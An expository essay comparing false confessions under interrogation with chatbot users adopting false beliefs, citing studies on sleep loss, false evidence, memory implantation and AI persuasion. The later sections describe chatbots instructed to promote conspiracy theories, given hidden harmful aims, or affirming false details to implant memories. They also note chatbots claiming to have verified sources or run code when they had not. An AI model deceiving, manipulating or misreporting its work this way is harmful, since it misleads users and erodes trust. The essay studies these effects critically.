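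The study's 88 students came to the laboratory three times. During the first visit, the computer displayed a warning never to press the Escape key because this could destroy valuable data. About a week later they returned for a night, and half slept for eight hours while the other half stayed awake under supervision. In the morning, each student received a written summary of their time in the laboratory, with the false claim that they had pressed the Escape key during the first visit. They were asked to confirm this by typing their name, and anyone who refused was asked again.

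| Signed the false statement | Slept | Stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| After the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| After both requests | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

After the first request, the odds of signing were 4.5 times as high for students who had stayed awake as for those who had slept. The share who signed was only about 2.8 times as high, because an odds ratio exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. The odds were also 4.5 times as high among students who rated themselves 6 or 7 on a seven-point sleepiness scale as among everyone else, whichever group they were in. Both estimates are imprecise because there were so few students, and the plausible range for the first is 1.7 to 11.8.

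Sleep loss had a stronger effect on students who tended to give quick, intuitive and wrong answers to logic puzzles. Mood did not seem to explain the result, because students who signed the statement felt no better or worse than those who refused. The tired students had not simply failed to read the statement, either. All but two of the 88 students passed a test of whether they were reading and understanding the materials, and excluding those two did not change the result.

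The experiment did not measure whether the students who signed believed the accusation. Some may have doubted their memory of a session a week earlier. Others may have just wanted to go home, and signing was the last step before they could leave. They also did not know what the consequences of signing would be, and none of them had to explain how the mistake had happened. The result is therefore good evidence that tired people sign more readily, but it does not show whether they are easier to convince.

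Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, describe two ways sleep loss could lead to a confession. A tired suspect may confess just to get some rest, which is compliance. But sleep loss also weakens working memory, attention and flexible thinking, and makes people rely more on mental shortcuts. If detectives then present false evidence, a suspect in this state could become confused enough to believe he is guilty. Krizan and Curran present this second route as a possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated.

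Two studies of memory make it more plausible. Mark Blagrove found in 1996 that people short of sleep were more suggestible to leading questions. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (2016), Lo, Chong and colleagues gave volunteers misleading information about an event they had witnessed and later tested their memory of it. Young adults who had missed a whole night's sleep were more likely than rested participants to include the misleading details in their answers, as were young adults and teenagers limited to five hours in bed for seven nights.

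Nobody in these memory tests accused the volunteers or offered to let them go in return for the right answer. A wish to escape is therefore a less likely explanation for their errors than for the signatures in the Escape-key experiment, although the volunteers could still have repeated suggested details without being sure of them. The week of short nights is also closer to ordinary life than a night in a police station, and many people sleep that little by choice.

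### Suspects cannot leave, but users come back

Unlike a suspect in custody, a chatbot user can stop at any time without agreeing to anything. So the wish to escape, a major reason for compliant confessions, can't explain why a user accepts a false claim.

In one respect, this difference makes the user's words better evidence of belief. A suspect may say "I did it" only because he wants to go home. A user who types that he has solved a famous problem in physics doesn't need to say so to end the conversation, and if he returns the next day to continue the work, he probably means it. He could still be playing a role or testing the chatbot, so what he does outside the conversation is stronger evidence.

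The preference for immediate consequences may still apply, but with the opposite effect. A suspect gets the quickest relief by ending the conversation, whereas a user who enjoys praise or company gets the quickest reward by continuing it, and the harm to his sleep, work and friendships comes later. This could explain why he stays for hours, but not why he believes what he reads.

A chatbot's constant availability removes the usual limits on a conversation. A friend gets tired, changes the subject or goes to bed, and a detective's shift ends. A chatbot will answer at 3 a.m. for as many nights as the user wants, subject to any usage limits. A user who cuts his sleep to five hours to keep going comes close to the conditions in which Lo and colleagues found more memory errors. He may not notice the effect because, as Krizan and Curran point out, people's sense of how sleepy they are is an imperfect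 guide to how impaired they are.

A user can also become attached to the chatbot. If he confides in it every evening, he may come to trust its opinion as he would a close friend's. He may also hesitate to show the conversation to a sceptical outsider, for fear of losing something he values. Detectives try to create some of this trust with displays of sympathy, but a suspect has obvious reasons to be wary.

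Attachment and long hours could then isolate the user. Police isolate a suspect at once and by force, whereas a user may gradually see less of other people because he prefers the chatbot or because they doubt his idea. Either way, he has fewer chances to hear an objection. But he is rarely as isolated as Zadorov was, since he can still phone a friend, search the web or ask a different chatbot.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

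A four-week randomized trial of 981 people gives some support to the link between heavy chatbot use and withdrawal from other people. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI assigned participants to a text chatbot or one of two voice versions, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, and they socialised less with other people. This held for every version and every type of conversation.

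However, the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but left participants largely free to decide how much to use it. The finding about heavy use is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use chatbots more, or both. The trial supports the first part of the proposed chain, from long hours to fewer human contacts. It does not test the step from fewer contacts to false conviction, because it did not track whether anyone acquired a false belief.

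Cause is also uncertain in individual cases. A man who thinks he has made a great discovery has good reason to stay up working on it, so his belief may explain the long hours. Sleeplessness and grandiose ideas can also both be symptoms of a manic episode, which may have begun before the chats became intense. Drizin and Leo's figures have a similar problem, because a suspect's resistance may have prolonged the questioning. To find out which came first, researchers would need to know what the user believed and how he was sleeping before the long conversations started.

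### Minutes in the laboratory

Experiments on chatbot persuasion do measure belief, but their conversations tend to be short. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. The exchange had three rounds and took about eight minutes, yet it lowered belief in the theory by about a fifth on average. A chatbot can evidently change a belief without exhausting the person. Long conversations may still have effects that such a short one can't show. Eight minutes is less than a hundredth of the average interrogation in Drizin and Leo's cases, and a delusional spiral can go on for weeks.

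Interrogation experiments have the same limitation. The students in the Escape-key study were asked to sign a confession only twice. In the procedure that Scherr and colleagues used, someone who denied all 20 acts would have spent about 140 minutes answering extra questions, roughly the length of a long but ordinary interrogation. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve sixteen hours of accusation, so researchers will probably still have to infer from real cases how extremely long interrogations affect belief.

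Researchers could run a safer experiment with chatbots. They could randomly assign people to short or long conversations about the same harmless claim, with the same arguments in both, and ask them privately what they believe before the conversation, straight after it and a week later. The design that Heemskerk and colleagues used suggests adding a group that spends just as long with the chatbot on unrelated topics. If only the people who kept discussing the claim became more certain of it, repetition would be the cause. If tiredness alone made people credulous, the group that discussed other topics should also be easier to persuade when the claim later came up.

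## False evidence and confident false claims

Tiredness and isolation make it harder for a suspect to find the flaw in a detective's claim. In most of the cases described so far, that claim was about evidence. Detectives told Peter Reilly that he had failed an infallible test, and they told Edgar Garrett about blood, hairs and shoeprints. Chatbots also offer false evidence for false claims, although usually nobody intends them to.

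### Why false proof persuades an honest person

Martin Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents fatally wounded in their Long Island home in 1988. A detective told him that his father had come out of a coma and named him as the attacker. This was a lie, and the father died without regaining consciousness. Tankleff did not think his father would lie, and he began to wonder whether he had blacked out and committed the crime himself. He soon recanted and never signed the confession the detective wrote out. A jury convicted him anyway, and he spent 17 years in prison before a court overturned the verdict.

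Tankleff had to reconcile his own memory with his father's supposed accusation. The simplest explanation was that the detective had made it up, but someone who doesn't know that American police are allowed to do this probably won't consider it. He also couldn't call the hospital to check. If the detective was honest and his father was right, his own memory had to be wrong.

Innocence can also leave people unguarded. In a mock-crime experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent ones explained that they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. Someone who trusts the process this much may also trust the evidence it produces.

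Detectives sometimes bluff instead, by mentioning evidence that nobody has examined yet, such as camera footage. An innocent suspect may confess just to end the questioning, expecting the footage to clear him later. Jeffrey Deskovic spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder before DNA cleared him. He later said of his confession, "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end." Such a bluff relies on the suspect's belief in his innocence and leaves it intact. In a false-evidence ploy, he has to explain a finished result, so the ploy seems more likely to change what he believes.

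### A false witness and a doctored video

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, by Kassin and Kiechel, introduced the computer-crash procedure and tested whether a false witness changes belief as well as behaviour. The experiment had 79 students in four groups, which differed in typing speed and in whether the confederate claimed to have seen the key press. Signing the confession meant getting a phone call from the professor in charge.

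To find out what the students believed, the researchers had a second confederate question them when the experimenter was not there. The confederate posed as the next participant and asked each student what had happened. The researchers counted students as believing they had hit the wrong key if they said they had, but not if they said only that the experimenter had accused them of it. The experimenter then asked each student to reconstruct the event, and some supplied details, such as having hit the key with the side of the hand.

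| Group | Signed | Believed it | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow typing, no witness | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast typing, no witness | 65% | 12% | 0% |
| Slow typing, false witness | 89% | 44% | 6% |
| Fast typing, false witness | 100% | 65% | 35% |

The false witness raised the share of students who signed a confession from 48% to 94%. Across all four groups, 69% signed, but only 28% came to believe they had hit the key, and 9% invented details. So more than half of the students who signed showed no sign of believing they had hit it.

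Fast typing gave students a reason to doubt their memory, but only 12% of the fast typists believed the accusation when there was no witness. With a witness, 44% of even the slow typists believed it. Self-doubt had little effect on belief until a witness added a confident claim, which fits the null result of Dudek and Polczyk, whose participants heard no such claim. Each group had only about 20 students, so the percentages are uncertain.

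In *Innocent but proven guilty* (2009), Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade had participants play a computer gambling game, then later falsely accused them of taking money from the bank when they should have paid it back. The researchers told some participants that a video showed the theft, and showed others a doctored video of it. All the participants confessed, and most came to believe they had done it. Those who saw the video resisted less and were more likely to believe they had done it than those who were only told about it. But taking the money could have been a slip, like hitting the wrong key, so participants did not have to reject a clear memory to believe the video.

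### What the experiments show together

In *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions*, Catlin, Wilson and colleagues (2024) pooled 29 experiments with mock suspects. One of their categories was the evidence ploy, which included false evidence and bluffs. They compared it with direct questioning (asking people whether they did it or asking them to sign) and with information-gathering interviews such as PEACE.

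The odds of a false confession were 2.98 times as high with an evidence ploy as with direct questioning, with a plausible range of 1.59 to 5.59. If 20 of 100 innocent people would confess under direct questioning, that ratio implies about 43 would confess when faced with a ploy. The odds were 4.47 times as high with a ploy as with information-gathering, but the plausible range is very wide, from 1.46 to 13.68. Only one experiment compared ploys with information-gathering directly, so most of the estimate comes from experiments that compared each method with something else.

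The direct and indirect comparisons in this analysis did not agree well. There were also signs that experiments with weak or null results had gone unpublished, which would make the effect look larger than it is. These problems leave the size of the effect uncertain, but we can still be fairly confident that evidence ploys increase false confessions in the laboratory. The ploys also produced fewer true confessions than information-gathering did (odds ratio 0.37), which weakens the argument that police need them to catch guilty people.

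The meta-analysis counted confessions but did not measure how many of the people who confessed believed what they said. The evidence about belief comes from a few experiments, such as those by Kassin and Kiechel and by Nash and Wade.

In a dissertation that Catlin and colleagues summarise, Wright found that false evidence had a stronger effect after a delay and when the experimenter repeated it. Written evidence drew the most confessions, while a photograph had no more effect than no evidence, so false evidence apparently does not have to be vivid to work. These findings may be relevant to chatbots, because their evidence is usually written and a long conversation gives them many chances to repeat a claim.

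### From a key press to a murder charge

The main criticism of these experiments is that they are too unlike a police interrogation. Welner and colleagues make this criticism of laboratory studies in general, but it is especially strong for false evidence. A murder suspect has far more to lose than a student, and so has far more reason to question the evidence. It is also harder to convince people that they killed someone than that they hit a wrong key. And students may trust a university researcher more than suspects trust a detective. All three differences could make false evidence look more powerful in the laboratory than it is in a police station.

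Welner and colleagues add that nobody has shown that a suspect can internalize a false confession without both distrusting his memory and seeing the police as allies. If they are right, false evidence alone would rarely change a suspect's belief about whether he committed a serious crime. False evidence from a chatbot would then be more worrying, because users usually see the chatbot as an ally.

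Some of the critics have a professional interest in the dispute. Two of the three, Welner and Janusewski, work at The Forensic Panel, a consulting practice that provides expert opinions for court cases. The Reid firm, which sells training that this research casts doubt on, hosts a copy of their review on its website, although that does not show that the firm influenced the review. The other side has interests too. Several leading confession researchers have testified for defendants, and Allison Redlich and Christian Meissner, who helped write the meta-analysis, also co-wrote the review by Kassin and colleagues that calls for a ban on false evidence.

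Defenders of the experiments can point to the cheating procedure, in which the accusation is more serious and participants know whether they broke the rules, but its results are mixed. In one experiment with 72 students, Jennifer Perillo and Kassin found that a bluff about evidence increased false confessions. A bluff about camera footage had no effect in another experiment, and neither did a fake confession signed by the other participant in a third. These differences could be due to chance, or false evidence may have less effect when people clearly remember what they did.

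Catlin and colleagues offer a broader defence. When they compared all accusatorial tactics with direct questioning, the cheating and computer-crash procedures gave similar results. Students in these experiments also show physical signs of stress, and in one study, innocent students confronted with false evidence reacted most strongly. Confessions followed a similar pattern when researchers threatened participants with legal rather than academic consequences.

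In a survey of 87 confession experts that Kassin and colleagues cite, 94% considered the link between false evidence and false confessions reliable enough to present in court. But those experts work in the field being criticized, so real cases answer the criticism better. Tankleff, Reilly and Garrett, all facing murder charges, began to doubt their own innocence after hearing false evidence. This shows that beliefs can change even when the stakes are high, though probably much less often than the 65% in Kassin and Kiechel's most susceptible group.

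### What a chatbot offers as proof

A chatbot can cite a study that does not exist or describe a real one wrongly. It can also say it has checked a source or run a calculation when it has not. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so some of these reports are true, which makes the false ones harder to recognise. Chatbots also write fluently about almost any subject, so their tone gives little indication of whether a claim is right.

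The user is then in a position somewhat like the suspect's. If he has no training in physics, he can't judge a derivation any better than Tankleff could judge what his father had said in hospital. Unlike Tankleff, he is free to check, but he may see no need to if the chatbot has just told him it verified the result.

### A chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true on a scale of 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had instructions to argue either for or against the theory. The analysis included only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75.

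| Version of the model | People | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

The model was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, and OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference. People whose chatbot argued for a theory typically went from being undecided to leaning towards it. Some moved much further. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, after the chatbot cited supposedly classified documents and independent laboratory findings. But when the version without safeguards argued for a theory, only 8% of people moved by 40 points or more.

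Participants could not easily tell that something was wrong. In their ratings, the chatbot that promoted a theory was more collaborative and made stronger arguments than the one that argued against it, and the two were about equally unbiased.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting the theories but hardly affected how well it refuted them. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was meant to promote a theory, it did not really do so, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. It often began these conversations by arguing for the theory, then turned against it as it presented the facts.

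False statements were not essential, however. The researchers had another AI system check the factual claims, about 40 per conversation. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations that promoted a theory, belief rose by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. The model could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. A detective could do the same by citing a genuine fingerprint from a house without mentioning that the suspect often visited it.

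Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard arguments for a theory that the AI had misled them, and a second chat corrected the specific false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended below its starting level. But the correction came within minutes, before anyone had time to build on the new belief or tell friends about it.

These experiments show what can happen when a chatbot argues for a false claim, but not how often chatbots do this without being instructed to. Like Kassin and Kiechel's fast typists, the participants had no clear memory to check the claim against.

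### Hidden aims and expert authority

Users are probably more likely to meet a chatbot that serves its owner's commercial interests than one instructed to promote a conspiracy theory. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) asked 1,035 people in the United States and Britain to choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some groups the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people towards risky investments. In others it had a hidden helpful aim, or none. The versions with hidden aims also used persuasive tactics, which could include flattery, fear and appeals to experts.

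People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, but this figure combines changes in both directions and includes people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The researchers measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

Shen and colleagues also scored the conversations with existing methods for detecting manipulation and deception. The scores had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved, except for a general rating of persuasiveness, which correlated only weakly (0.14). Screening chatbot replies for manipulative language may therefore not protect users, because a reply can change someone's mind without looking manipulative.

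A third experiment tested expert authority, which also makes a detective's laboratory report persuasive. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people twelve tasks each. The AI's replies were either neutral or invoked experts, urgency, popularity or the common good. Replies that invoked experts had the highest combined score for compliance, trust and emotional reaction (0.58 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for neutral replies).

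The result is plausible but weak evidence, because the score does not include belief and the paper's statistics are inconsistent. The main effect size is about twice what the accompanying test result implies, and the correlation between manipulation strength and the score appears as both 0.71 and 0.90.

### Whether intent matters to the believer

A detective who uses a false-evidence ploy knows that the evidence does not exist, whereas a chatbot that makes up a reference in ordinary use generally has no instruction to mislead anyone. Costello and colleagues see something deliberate in their model's behavior, because it could tell which false claims to avoid when they told it to be accurate. But in their experiments, the researchers gave the model the aim of promoting a theory.

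Police can also mislead a suspect without lying. In 1999 Victoria Banks got out of an Alabama jail by claiming to be pregnant. When the sheriff later came looking for the baby, she said she had miscarried. He didn't believe her, and after several days of intense interrogation, her estranged husband Medell confessed that the child had been born alive and was buried near his property. Doctors then established that she could not have been pregnant. The sheriff seems to have sincerely believed there was a baby. It is unclear whether Medell ever did.

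Welner and colleagues describe a more common version of this problem. An officer truthfully tells a suspect that a friend has named him as the main culprit. The friend's statement is false, but the suspect thinks it is too strong to contest and falsely confesses to a smaller role.

People are more likely to believe a source that seems honest and well informed, and someone who is sincerely mistaken can seem that way as easily as a liar can, perhaps more easily, since they have nothing to hide. Intent probably matters more over a whole conversation than in a single claim. A detective chooses each piece of evidence to support the same conclusion, whereas random errors should support different conclusions, and some would count against the false belief. Errors would consistently support the false belief only if something biased them toward it, and a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user could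 do that without any intent to deceive.

Intent may also affect how people react when they learn that a claim was false. A suspect who learns that the detective lied about the blood has good reason to doubt everything else the detective told him, whereas a user who learns that a chatbot got one reference wrong may treat it as a slip and keep the theory. In the correction that Costello and colleagues used, the researchers admitted that the AI had misled people, which is closer to the suspect's situation. The correction's effect may therefore overstate how well ordinary fact-checking would work on a belief that grew out of a chatbot's unintended errors.

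## Leading questions and false memories

A detective can give a suspect a false detail by putting it in a question, without claiming to have evidence for it. Detectives suggested to one suspect, Tom Sawyer, that the lights in the victim's home had been off, which gave him a reason for not remembering and a dark room to picture. Details suggested this way can make a false confession look true to a jury, and they may also help convince the suspect that it is true.

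### How a detail changes hands

In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and a colleague showed people a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. Their estimates changed markedly depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "collided". Loftus later showed that misleading information people receive after an event can lead them to describe the event wrongly.

A leading question asks about one thing and takes another for granted. Suppose a detective asks a suspect where he threw the knife after leaving by the back door. The suspect is innocent and doesn't know how the killer left, but he is trying to cooperate, so he guesses that he threw it in the yard. He has now accepted that he left by the back door, though no one asked him whether he did. An hour later the detective says, "So you went out the back, like you told us," and asks what he saw there. By the time someone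 types up the statement, both men may remember the suspect volunteering that he left by the back door.

The suspect misremembers where the detail came from, which is a failure of source monitoring, and repetition makes the mistake harder to undo. According to *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory*, people become more confident in false memories as rehearsal makes the memories richer and more coherent. The detective can make the same mistake, and may then honestly testify that he never mentioned a back door.

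### What innocent people "knew"

The law professor Brandon Garrett (2010), in *The Substance of False Confessions*, looked for such details in the records of proven false confessions. Forty of the first 250 people exonerated by DNA in the United States had falsely confessed, and he obtained trial or pretrial records for 38 of them. In 36 of these cases (95%), police reported that the suspect had given specific details of how the crime happened. One of the two exceptions was Freddie Peacock, a mentally disabled man who could say only "I did it, I did it." In 27 of the 38 cases (71%), detectives stressed that the details were not public or that other evidence confirmed them.

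None of these people had been at the crime scene. They could have guessed some details or picked them up from the news, but Garrett concludes that in many cases the police probably disclosed them during questioning. The written records rarely show how this happened or whether the officers knew they were doing it.

Jeffrey Deskovic's case shows how persuasive such details can be. According to the police, he drew an accurate diagram of three crime scenes that had never been made public, and said he had hit the victim with a Gatorade bottle. They testified that they searched the next day and found a Gatorade bottle cap. DNA tests excluded him before the trial, but the prosecutor told the jury to disregard them and argued that Deskovic knew things only the killer could know. After his exoneration, an official inquiry gave two possible explanations: the police had given him the information, or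 their questioning at his school and elsewhere had spread it around the community.

*Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) adds 26 such cases, for a total of 66. Police had apparently recorded only one of the 66 interrogations in full. That suspect, Johnny Williams, could say nothing about the crime beyond "I guess I did it." One case proves little, but we would expect this result if the details in the other confessions came from unrecorded questioning. In six of the newer cases, police videotaped the final statement, which does not show how the suspect learned what to say.

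Garrett warns that these cases are not representative of false confessions in general. A detailed confession is probably more likely to lead to a conviction, and his collection includes only people who had been convicted. The 95% figure therefore probably overstates how often false confessions contain such details.

Chat logs, by contrast, usually show who introduced each detail. In an interrogation, facts about the crime pass mainly from the police to the suspect, but in a conversation with a chatbot, influence can run in both directions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a statistical analysis of real chat logs, found that users and chatbots amplified each other's false beliefs.

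### Students who recalled crimes they had not committed

Contamination explains how a suspect can give accurate details of a crime he knows nothing about, but not how someone comes to falsely remember committing one. In *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, Shaw and Porter (2015) tried to produce such memories in Canadian university students.

The researchers asked the students' parents or other caregivers about events in the students' lives between the ages of 11 and 14. They chose 60 students who had been through at least one highly emotional event at that age but had never been in trouble with the police. An interviewer then falsely told half of them that they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. She falsely told the other half that they had been through an emotional event that wasn't a crime, such as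 a dog attack.

Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, roughly a week apart. The interviewer always began with the true event, which made her seem well informed. She then introduced the false one with some accurate details from the questionnaire, including the city where the student had lived and the name of a friend who had supposedly been there. Nobody recalled the false event at first.

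The interviewer then used several techniques associated with false confessions. She told the students that their parents had described the event, and that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough. She guided them in picturing the event and asked them to practise every night at home. She was friendly, left long silences for them to fill, and seemed disappointed but sympathetic when they remembered nothing. If they asked whether a detail was right, she might say that it sounded like their parents' description but that the details had to come from them.

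By the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 21 of the 30 students accused of a crime (70%) as having a false memory of it. The figure for the other events was similar, at 23 of 30 (77%). Students with a false memory of a crime gave an average of 72 details about it. Of the 15 who falsely remembered an assault, with or without a weapon, 11 described their contact with the police.

The interviewer had supplied only a few of these details, and the students imagined the rest. Shaw and Porter suggest that the students' idea of what the event could have been like gradually became their idea of what it was like. But the students rated their confidence in these memories at only 2.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.3 for the true event.

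The experiment had no group interviewed without these techniques, so it cannot show which of them mattered. One person, a doctoral student trained in police interviewing, conducted all the interviews. The students faced no apparent consequences for saying they had committed a crime at age 12.

### Memories or beliefs

In 2018 the psychologist Kimberley Wade and two colleagues argued that Shaw and Porter had counted two different things as false memories. Some students may have felt that they remembered the crime, while others may only have accepted that it happened and speculated about the details.

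Wade and her colleagues had two trained judges recode the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges also found a false-memory rate of 70%. They then applied two established schemes that separate memories from beliefs. Under these schemes, only 8 or 9 of the 30 students (27% or 30%) had a false memory of the crime, while another 13 (43%) accepted that it had happened or had images of it without seeming to remember it.

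More than 300 members of the public also read some of the transcripts, all of which Shaw and Porter had classified as false memories. When the judges agreed that a transcript showed a memory, the readers' average confidence that the student was remembering something was 66 out of 100 in one experiment and 52 in another. When the judges had reclassified it as a belief, the averages were 17 and 22.

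Shaw replied that nobody can reliably separate memories from beliefs by reading a transcript, and that only the participants know whether they feel they are remembering. Research on internalized confessions also puts the two in one category. She accepted, however, that it would have been useful to report them separately. The recoding is more convincing on the question of memory, since a "memory" that neither trained judges nor ordinary readers recognise as one is a weak basis for a 70% figure. (The British Psychological Society reported that the original paper also contained some numerical errors, but they did not alter its main findings.)

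For comparison with chatbots, though, the beliefs matter as much as the memories. After learning that the event was invented, 50 of the 60 students said they had believed it happened and that they had forgotten it. Some may have said this to please the interviewer or to explain why they had gone along with her. Even so, their answers suggest that about two hours of friendly, suggestive conversation can convince many people that an invented event happened to them, even if most never come to remember it.

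### How often a whole event can be implanted

The dispute over Shaw and Porter's experiment is part of an older one that began with a 1995 study by Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell. They gave 24 adults descriptions of childhood events, supposedly from relatives. The researchers had made up one of the events, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. About a quarter of the participants came to say they remembered it.

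A later analysis pooled 423 transcripts from eight studies of this kind. It classified 30% of participants as having a false memory and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree. The false memory rate rose to 46% when the suggestion included personal details and an imagination exercise but no photograph.

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews argued in 2016 that at most 15% of people are susceptible to false childhood memories. In *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (2016), Nash, Wade and colleagues replied that the true figure was higher, and that such memories become richer and more likely with each interview. They also denied that the data could set any upper limit.

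In 2023, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people and a preregistered analysis plan. Their paper, *Lost in the mall again*, reported false memories in 35% of participants. The following year, Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the same transcripts in *Lost in the Mall?* and reached a very different figure.

| How researchers identified a false memory in the Irish data | Share of participants |
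|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues' coding, full or partial memory | 35% |
| Murphy and colleagues' coding, full memory only | 8% |
| Participants' own reports that they remembered the event | 14% |
| Andrews and Brewin's stricter criteria | 4% |

Andrews and Brewin counted how many of six central details each person recalled. People the first team had classified as having a false memory recalled fewer than two on average. Some 20% of those with supposedly full memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not recall being lost at all. About half also described something that may really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else.

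Wade and colleagues responded in 2025 with *Still Lost in the Mall*. They argued that people build memories partly from fragments of real experience and general knowledge, so we should expect a false memory to contain some truth. If someone once got lost at a fair and now remembers it happening in a mall, suggestion has changed the memory. They added that even a low rate of false memories can matter in practice.

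Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, largely side with the sceptics but find a weakness in both analyses. They measured how closely each team's coders agreed, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On some measures it fell to 0.60 for Murphy and colleagues and 0.49 for Andrews and Brewin, well below the usual standard of about 0.8. Another team following the same instructions could therefore get different figures.

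The two sides also disagree about whether laboratory experiments overstate the risk in real cases. Wade and colleagues think the experiments may understate it, because real cases can involve stronger influences. Szojka and colleagues, whose main concern is allegations of child sexual abuse, point out that the experiments depend on an unusual set of deceptions, including false testimony from a trusted relative. Getting lost is also easy to imagine, and in a 1999 study they cite, children were much more likely to accept a false suggestion that they had been lost than one about an unfamiliar medical procedure.

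Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that suggestion can produce false memories. They disagree about how often it produces memories of whole events that have no basis in the person's life, and the sceptics have shown that the 35% figure does not measure this. Their own figure of 4% probably underestimates how many people the suggestion affected, because it leaves out those who mixed it with something real. An interrogator or a chatbot could do harm by causing someone either to remember an event that is wholly false or to mix a suggestion with a real memory.

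### A chatbot that questioned witnesses

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could plant false details by asking leading questions. Loftus was one of the authors. Two hundred people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery, two and a half minutes long. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups of 50:

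- The control group answered no questions before the memory test.
- The survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.
- The third group answered the same questions from a scripted "AI police chatbot", which gave no feedback.
- The fourth group answered them from a chatbot that used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to comment on each answer.

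The researchers had told the GPT-4 chatbot to affirm the wrong answers to the misleading questions. When a participant said yes to the question about the car, the chatbot called the answer correct, repeated the false detail, explained why it was important and praised the participant's attention. It also disputed correct answers. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

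Everyone then took a memory test, and most took it again a week later. The percentages are the share of the five false details that the average participant accepted, not the share of participants who accepted them.

| Group | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
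| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the survey did. False memories increased when a chatbot also commented on people's answers. This fits earlier experiments that Chan and colleagues cite, in which confirming feedback strengthened false memories. But the comments also repeated and embellished the false details, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from approval and how much from hearing the details again.

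Chan and colleagues interpret the steady figure for the GPT-4 chatbot as a sign that the false memories it induced were more stable. The other groups' figures rose, however, so the chatbot's went from about 15 percentage points above the survey's to 8. The control group's figure nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test had introduced the false details. After a week, people who had used the GPT-4 chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

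This is an early result from a chatbot designed to mislead. It shows how strong the effect of affirming a false detail can be, but not how often an ordinary chatbot would affirm one. The participants also thought the chatbot was a police system with records of the crime, which gave its corrections an authority that a general-purpose chatbot may not have.

### Later experiments with AI-made errors

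*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), by much of the same group, tested a subtler approach. Its 180 participants each read an article on a subject such as elections in Thailand or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-written summary of it, others discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. In both the summaries and the chats, the AI either kept to the facts or mixed in a few false points.

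People who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article and remembered the fewest true points. According to the paper's abstract, misleading summaries also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a news report on the study, says the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people. The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they remembered, whereas the police chatbot in the earlier experiment made people more confident in their errors. A chatbot that slips in false points may therefore confuse people without convincing them, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

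The researchers tested memory only shortly after the conversation. Hedrih also points out that the articles had no personal importance for the participants, who had no other source to compare them with. In a third experiment from the group, summarised by the MIT Media Lab, people who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the original images.

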